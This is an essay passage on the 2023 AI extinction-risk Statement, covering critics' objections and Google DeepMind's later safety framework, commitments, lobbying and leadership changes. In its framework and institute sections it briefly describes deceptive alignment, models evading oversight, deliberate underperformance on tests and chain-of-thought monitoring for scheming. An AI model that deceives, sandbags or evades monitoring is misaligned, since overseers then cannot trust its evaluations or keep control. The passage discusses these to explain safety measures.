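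On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun of Meta wrote that "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he said they were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He also accused Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the person he was addressing of giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

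LeCun defended open-source AI, which anyone can download, modify and run. He said that if governments frightened by talk of extinction regulated it out of existence, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the platforms through which people get their information. He thought this would be bad for democracy and cultural diversity. Futurism summarised his view as a warning that powerful companies were a far bigger threat than rogue AI.

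Hassabis rejected the accusation, telling CNBC's Arjun Kharpal that DeepMind wasn't trying to achieve regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago. His denial doesn't prove much, but neither does LeCun's post, which didn't identify any rule Hassabis had asked for that would have banned open models. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, since strict rules on open models would have hurt Meta, which was giving away its own. He was right that DeepMind had unusual access to the British government, which gave it an opportunity for capture. But capture depends on what a company gets from its access, and Britain did not pass a law that could burden Google's smaller competitors.

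Andrew Ng made a similar charge that month. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, one of the two teams that became Google DeepMind. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Hinton does not fit this theory well. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had left Google earlier in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and by then he had no employer to protect from open-source competitors.

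The Statement can't cause regulatory capture, because it doesn't propose a rule. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, nevertheless told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that people in the industry had made an "explicit statement" that they wanted to be regulated. Altman had told Congress this, but signing the 22-word Statement was not a request for regulation.

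The objection became easier to assess in July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier models. Axios said the body's tests could favour the biggest firms because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

The design partly answers this criticism, because its capability thresholds would spare most start-ups and its board would be mostly independent. But a small company that built a frontier model would face the same tests as Google with far fewer people to handle them, and the industry would provide most of the money. These are good reasons to watch how the thresholds and the board turn out, but not to go without tests, since a model that helps somebody make a pathogen is dangerous whoever built it.

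Axios also observed that the people lobbying hardest for regulation had the most money and computing power, and the most to lose from a slowdown. Their companies might want to write the rules before somebody else does, but they also take a risk by asking for rules that could slow them down.

### Present harms

Other critics thought warnings of extinction did harm by diverting attention. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies bias in algorithms, told Wong that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. Wong listed some of these problems: facial recognition that works badly for black people, biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and fake pornography. He suggested that extinction gets more attention because it would hurt everyone, whereas algorithms mostly hurt marginalised people, whom the powerful find easy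 to ignore.

The policies these critics wanted did not depend on a theory of superintelligence. Companies would document their training data and answer for harmful output, and governments would enforce existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that some of the people promoting fear of autonomous AI were the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on the known risks of AI and stop distracting people with speculative ones.

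Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain the Statement differently. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose followers care a great deal about humanity's distant future. In their view, some signers warn about extinction because this ideology has taught them to. That conflicts with the publicity objection, because people driven by an ideology mean what they say. The explanation may fit some signers, but hundreds of people signed, and many came from unrelated fields.

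Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were also important and urgent. "Societies can manage multiple risks at once," he said. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" The Statement's rarely quoted preamble, as printed in TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn*, also mentions a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society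 or about its benefits.

The participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading the catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. So worrying more about one danger doesn't seem to make the public worry less about another.

That is good evidence for Hendrycks where ordinary people are concerned. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said they worried about after reading a few headlines, not how companies spend their safety budgets or which bills legislators find time for. Their study therefore doesn't address the AI Now Institute's complaint that existential risk often eclipsed material harms in policy fights and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. A parliament has limited time, so work on existential risk could leave less of it for material harms even if members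 remained just as concerned about them.

Government actions in 2023 don't fully support either side. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden issued an executive order that dealt with bias, lost jobs and national security. The EU carried on with the AI Act. Britain fits the critics' account better, since Sunak talked about superintelligence and put off regulation. But he had planned light regulation before the Statement, so it is hard to blame the Statement for the delay.

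### Motives and truth

The objections about publicity and regulatory capture concern the signers' motives. Both could be correct even if the statement is true.

The distraction objection is relevant to the statement because the signers said that extinction risk should be a global priority, which is a claim about what deserves attention. Someone could accept that the risk exists and still think other problems should come first. Lazar and colleagues, for instance, argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology.

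A few critics denied the risk outright. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the claim "BS" on Twitter and said the real dangers were global warming and nuclear weapons, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Whittaker told Wong that new models were "just more data and parameters", without fundamental changes in how they worked. That argument was weak even then, because more data and parameters might be enough to create the risk. Models have since become far more capable.

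*Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, a letter on the website of Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, argues that people have often panicked about new technology. They once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. The writer concedes that the fear of AI is more intense and that prominent scientists share it. These examples are a good reason to distrust panic, but they leave out the warnings that came true. Hendrycks instead compared the signers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

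The signers' motives matter most to people who rely on their word, as Sunak did when he said that leaders should act because the developers themselves were worried. If Hassabis signed for commercial reasons, his signature should count for less in that argument, but Hinton's and Bengio's would count as much as before.

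## What the lab did after its leaders signed

Some of the lab's work that best fits the Statement came before it. On 24 May 2023, six days before the Statement appeared, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers should test whether a model could do extreme harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people, and whether it was inclined to. Developers would then use the results to guide decisions about training, security and release.

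Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme harm" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, which is far short of extinction. Several of the co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and the lab's own Mary Phuong, Vijay Bolina and Allan Dafoe, also signed the Statement. It can't have prompted the paper, and more likely the same worry led them to write the paper and sign the Statement.

### Promises to governments

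In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests. The White House had called in the chief executives of Google and other AI companies in early May, before the Statement, and there is no known link between the Statement and the commitments.

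Google made a stronger promise in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. This is much closer to a promise to stop than anything in the Statement. The Statement may have contributed indirectly to these commitments through Rishi Sunak, who hosted the preceding summit at Bletchley Park.

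In April 2025 the lab's researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages. Rohin Shah led the work and Shane Legg was a co-author. They concentrated on misuse and on misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. They proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers would first try to train a model to behave well, using other AI systems to help people judge its work, and then monitor and restrict it as if the training had failed. The severe harms they aimed to prevent include events that permanently destroy humanity. No evidence connects the paper to the Statement, and Legg's concern about AI risk goes back to at least 2011.

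### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The lab first published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The newest version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. One such level concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the procedure for it runs roughly as follows:

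1. The lab defines the threshold. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
2. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations". They try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, because attackers might do the same. They also set an alert threshold a little below the critical level, in case a model crosses that level before the next full assessment.
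3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, with outside experts if necessary. If they think it is still a long way off, they may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.
4. If the model reaches the critical level, the lab should protect its weights against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups. Before external release, staff must also build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, detecting attempts to trick it and closing abusive accounts. They write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether to accept it.

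The third step had a practical effect in August 2025, when the lab judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios to reach the alert threshold and added safeguards as a precaution.

The first step is inexact because the lab doesn't put a number on "severe". In its framework report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from CBRN attacks as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. That uncertainty leaves the staff who apply the threshold a lot of discretion.

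They can also decide what counts as acceptable. When they weigh the remaining risk, they may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since one more such model would then add little danger. They may relax security for a similar reason. This procedure applies Hassabis's argument about rivals. It is reasonable for a single release, but if every lab followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. The lab partly acknowledges the problem, writing that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

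The framework's safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, so the lab can keep using and developing a dangerous model internally as long as the weights are secure enough. The framework implies that the lab should stop work on a model it can't secure, but unlike the Seoul commitments, it doesn't state this explicitly. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the framework. The closest passage is about AI that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, which the lab thinks "could be catastrophic" in the wrong hands.

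### What has changed since 2024

The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added procedures for "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and narrowed the framework's definitions to the threats that called for the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025).

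In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels, which is closely related to loss of control, when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the lab can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The lab then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use.

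An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement but found its governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens if executives overrule them. Google DeepMind isn't the only developer with such a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published one.

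There is no known evidence that the Statement led to the framework. The framework's method of testing for dangerous capabilities more plausibly comes from the May 2023 evaluation paper.

### The framework applied to Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows the framework closely. For CBRN, staff described the threats, tested the model against the critical and tracked levels, and included tests by independent outsiders. They also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a reassuring result worthless.

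In a long chapter on loss of control, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in stages. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), the model went first to a group of cybersecurity defenders at the end of October, and Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. This was less than two weeks after the first announcement, which gave outsiders little time to find problems in a new frontier model.

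### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been much less forthcoming in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, and soon made it free for anybody to use, without publishing a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short card on 16 April and a more detailed one at the end of the month.

Fortune (2025) reported that the delay appeared to break Google's promises to governments. Google had also agreed in Seoul to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing its models. When Fortune asked whether the American or British government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer directly.

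In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had been rigorously checked, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. It had said earlier that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

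Google says it tested the model before release. The testing matters more than the documentation, but outsiders need the documentation to check Google's claim. Calling a model experimental also doesn't reduce the harm it could do if anyone with an internet connection can use it. The critics were right about this. The dispute was about the promises of 2023 and 2024, and the Statement had no known part in it.

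### The weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the same day the lab published version 2.0 of its framework, Google removed a list of forbidden applications from its AI Principles. The company had adopted the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. The list covered weapons, as well as surveillance technology that violated international norms.

Hassabis and James Manyika, who both signed the Statement, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google also promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

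This reversed a position Hassabis had once held firmly. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he obtained "red lines" that included a ban on military use. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 of the lab's staff, about 5%, had signed a letter that May asking it to end its military contracts.

Hassabis and Manyika have a reasonable argument that democracies need to defend themselves, but the change shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made only to itself. The change doesn't contradict the Statement, which doesn't mention military AI. The only connection between the two decisions is that the same people made them.

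### Lobbying on AI laws

Google's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the statement's call to treat AI risk as a "global priority". In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, including some from Google DeepMind, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it that September.

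In March 2025 Google asked the Trump administration to support federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. It also argued against disclosure rules it considered too broad and against holding developers responsible for what their customers did. In June the Financial Times reported that Google was among the companies lobbying for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

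Google responds that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and that the country needs a single national approach. Its executives often say that AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. One good federal law would be better than fifty inconsistent state laws, and it would also suit the American standards body that Hassabis proposed in 2026. But Congress had no such law ready in 2025, so a ban on state laws would have left frontier models with very few rules for years.

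Google has lobbied against some rules but accepted others. In July 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including the chapter on safety, while complaining that European regulation could slow innovation. Meta refused to sign. The lobbying has no known link to the Statement, and Google lobbied as a company, so its positions may not reflect what the lab's signers wanted.

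### The staff letters

Some employees have asked for more than their leaders did. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish people who went public when those channels failed. They warned that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction and cited the Statement as evidence that other experts agreed, though it was probably not the reason for their demands.

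*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) gave the two labs equal prominence, but 11 of the 13 people who signed the employees' letter came from OpenAI. Only two had worked at Google DeepMind: Neel Nanda, who was still there, and Ramana Kumar, who had left. The letter is therefore weak evidence of discontent at Google DeepMind, though fear of reprisals may have kept others from signing.

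More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They work at several companies, so the total doesn't measure opinion at Google DeepMind. Their request resembles the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis had mentioned two weeks earlier. It has no known connection with the Statement.

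In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a former Google DeepMind employee warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent this might be running out, according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

### Whether a signature binds the lab

Hassabis signed the statement personally, and it contained no promise, so his signature could not have bound Google, even with the board's approval. Google made the White House and Seoul commitments, by contrast, as a company, and they require particular actions. But they were voluntary, and in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could decide for itself when a model counted as released.

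Laws now make this harder. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report no later than the release of a new frontier model. The law makes an exception for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, so Google could still try calling a release experimental, but the argument would be difficult for a model that everyone can use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. That sum is trivial for Google, although a public finding that it had broken a safety law would hurt it more.

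The difference between a person's commitment and a company's became more important on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with more time for AGI strategy and for Isomorphic Labs, the company's drug discovery unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini's development. Neither he nor Sundar Pichai, to whom he reports, is known to have signed the Statement.

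Nolan described a company under pressure, whose next flagship model was months late and several of whose leading researchers had left for rivals. Nothing suggests that the Statement or a dispute about safety led to the change. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Someone else now manages the releases, though he can still argue for caution inside Alphabet.

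Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Whoever runs Google DeepMind still faces pressure from shareholders, whether or not they signed the 2023 statement.

### The DeepMind Institute

Six weeks later, on 16 September, the lab opened the DeepMind Institute, led by Hassabis, Legg and Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum for Google's researchers and outsiders to discuss the biggest questions about AGI. All three leaders signed the Statement, but there is no evidence that the Statement led to the institute. They said they started it because AGI was approaching.

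The DeepMind Institute opened with essays on three subjects. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption, and Stephen Cave proposed principles for a "new utopianism". In the essay most relevant to extinction risk, Shah and Anca Dragan argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because people can monitor it for scheming and deception.

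According to 凤凰网科技, Shah and Dragan also criticised OpenAI over what they saw as a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. They thought that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. But they also thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent. Their proposal is useful, and it also suits Google because it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

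The institute can publish ideas, but Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, and his public remarks have mostly concerned models and products. When he and Hassabis launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, they called it Google's most secure model yet and said it had undergone the company's most comprehensive safety evaluations. They were describing safety as a quality of a product, which they could do whether or not they worried about extinction.

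In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Seven weeks earlier, the Argon report had found no significant acceleration of AI research overall. Both could be true if the newer models help more or if he was using the term loosely. Under the framework, a model reaches a critical level once people have used it to make AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past, and the lab then recommends stricter security than it does for CBRN uplift. If Kavukcuoglu meant what he said, the lab should explain how close its models are to that level.
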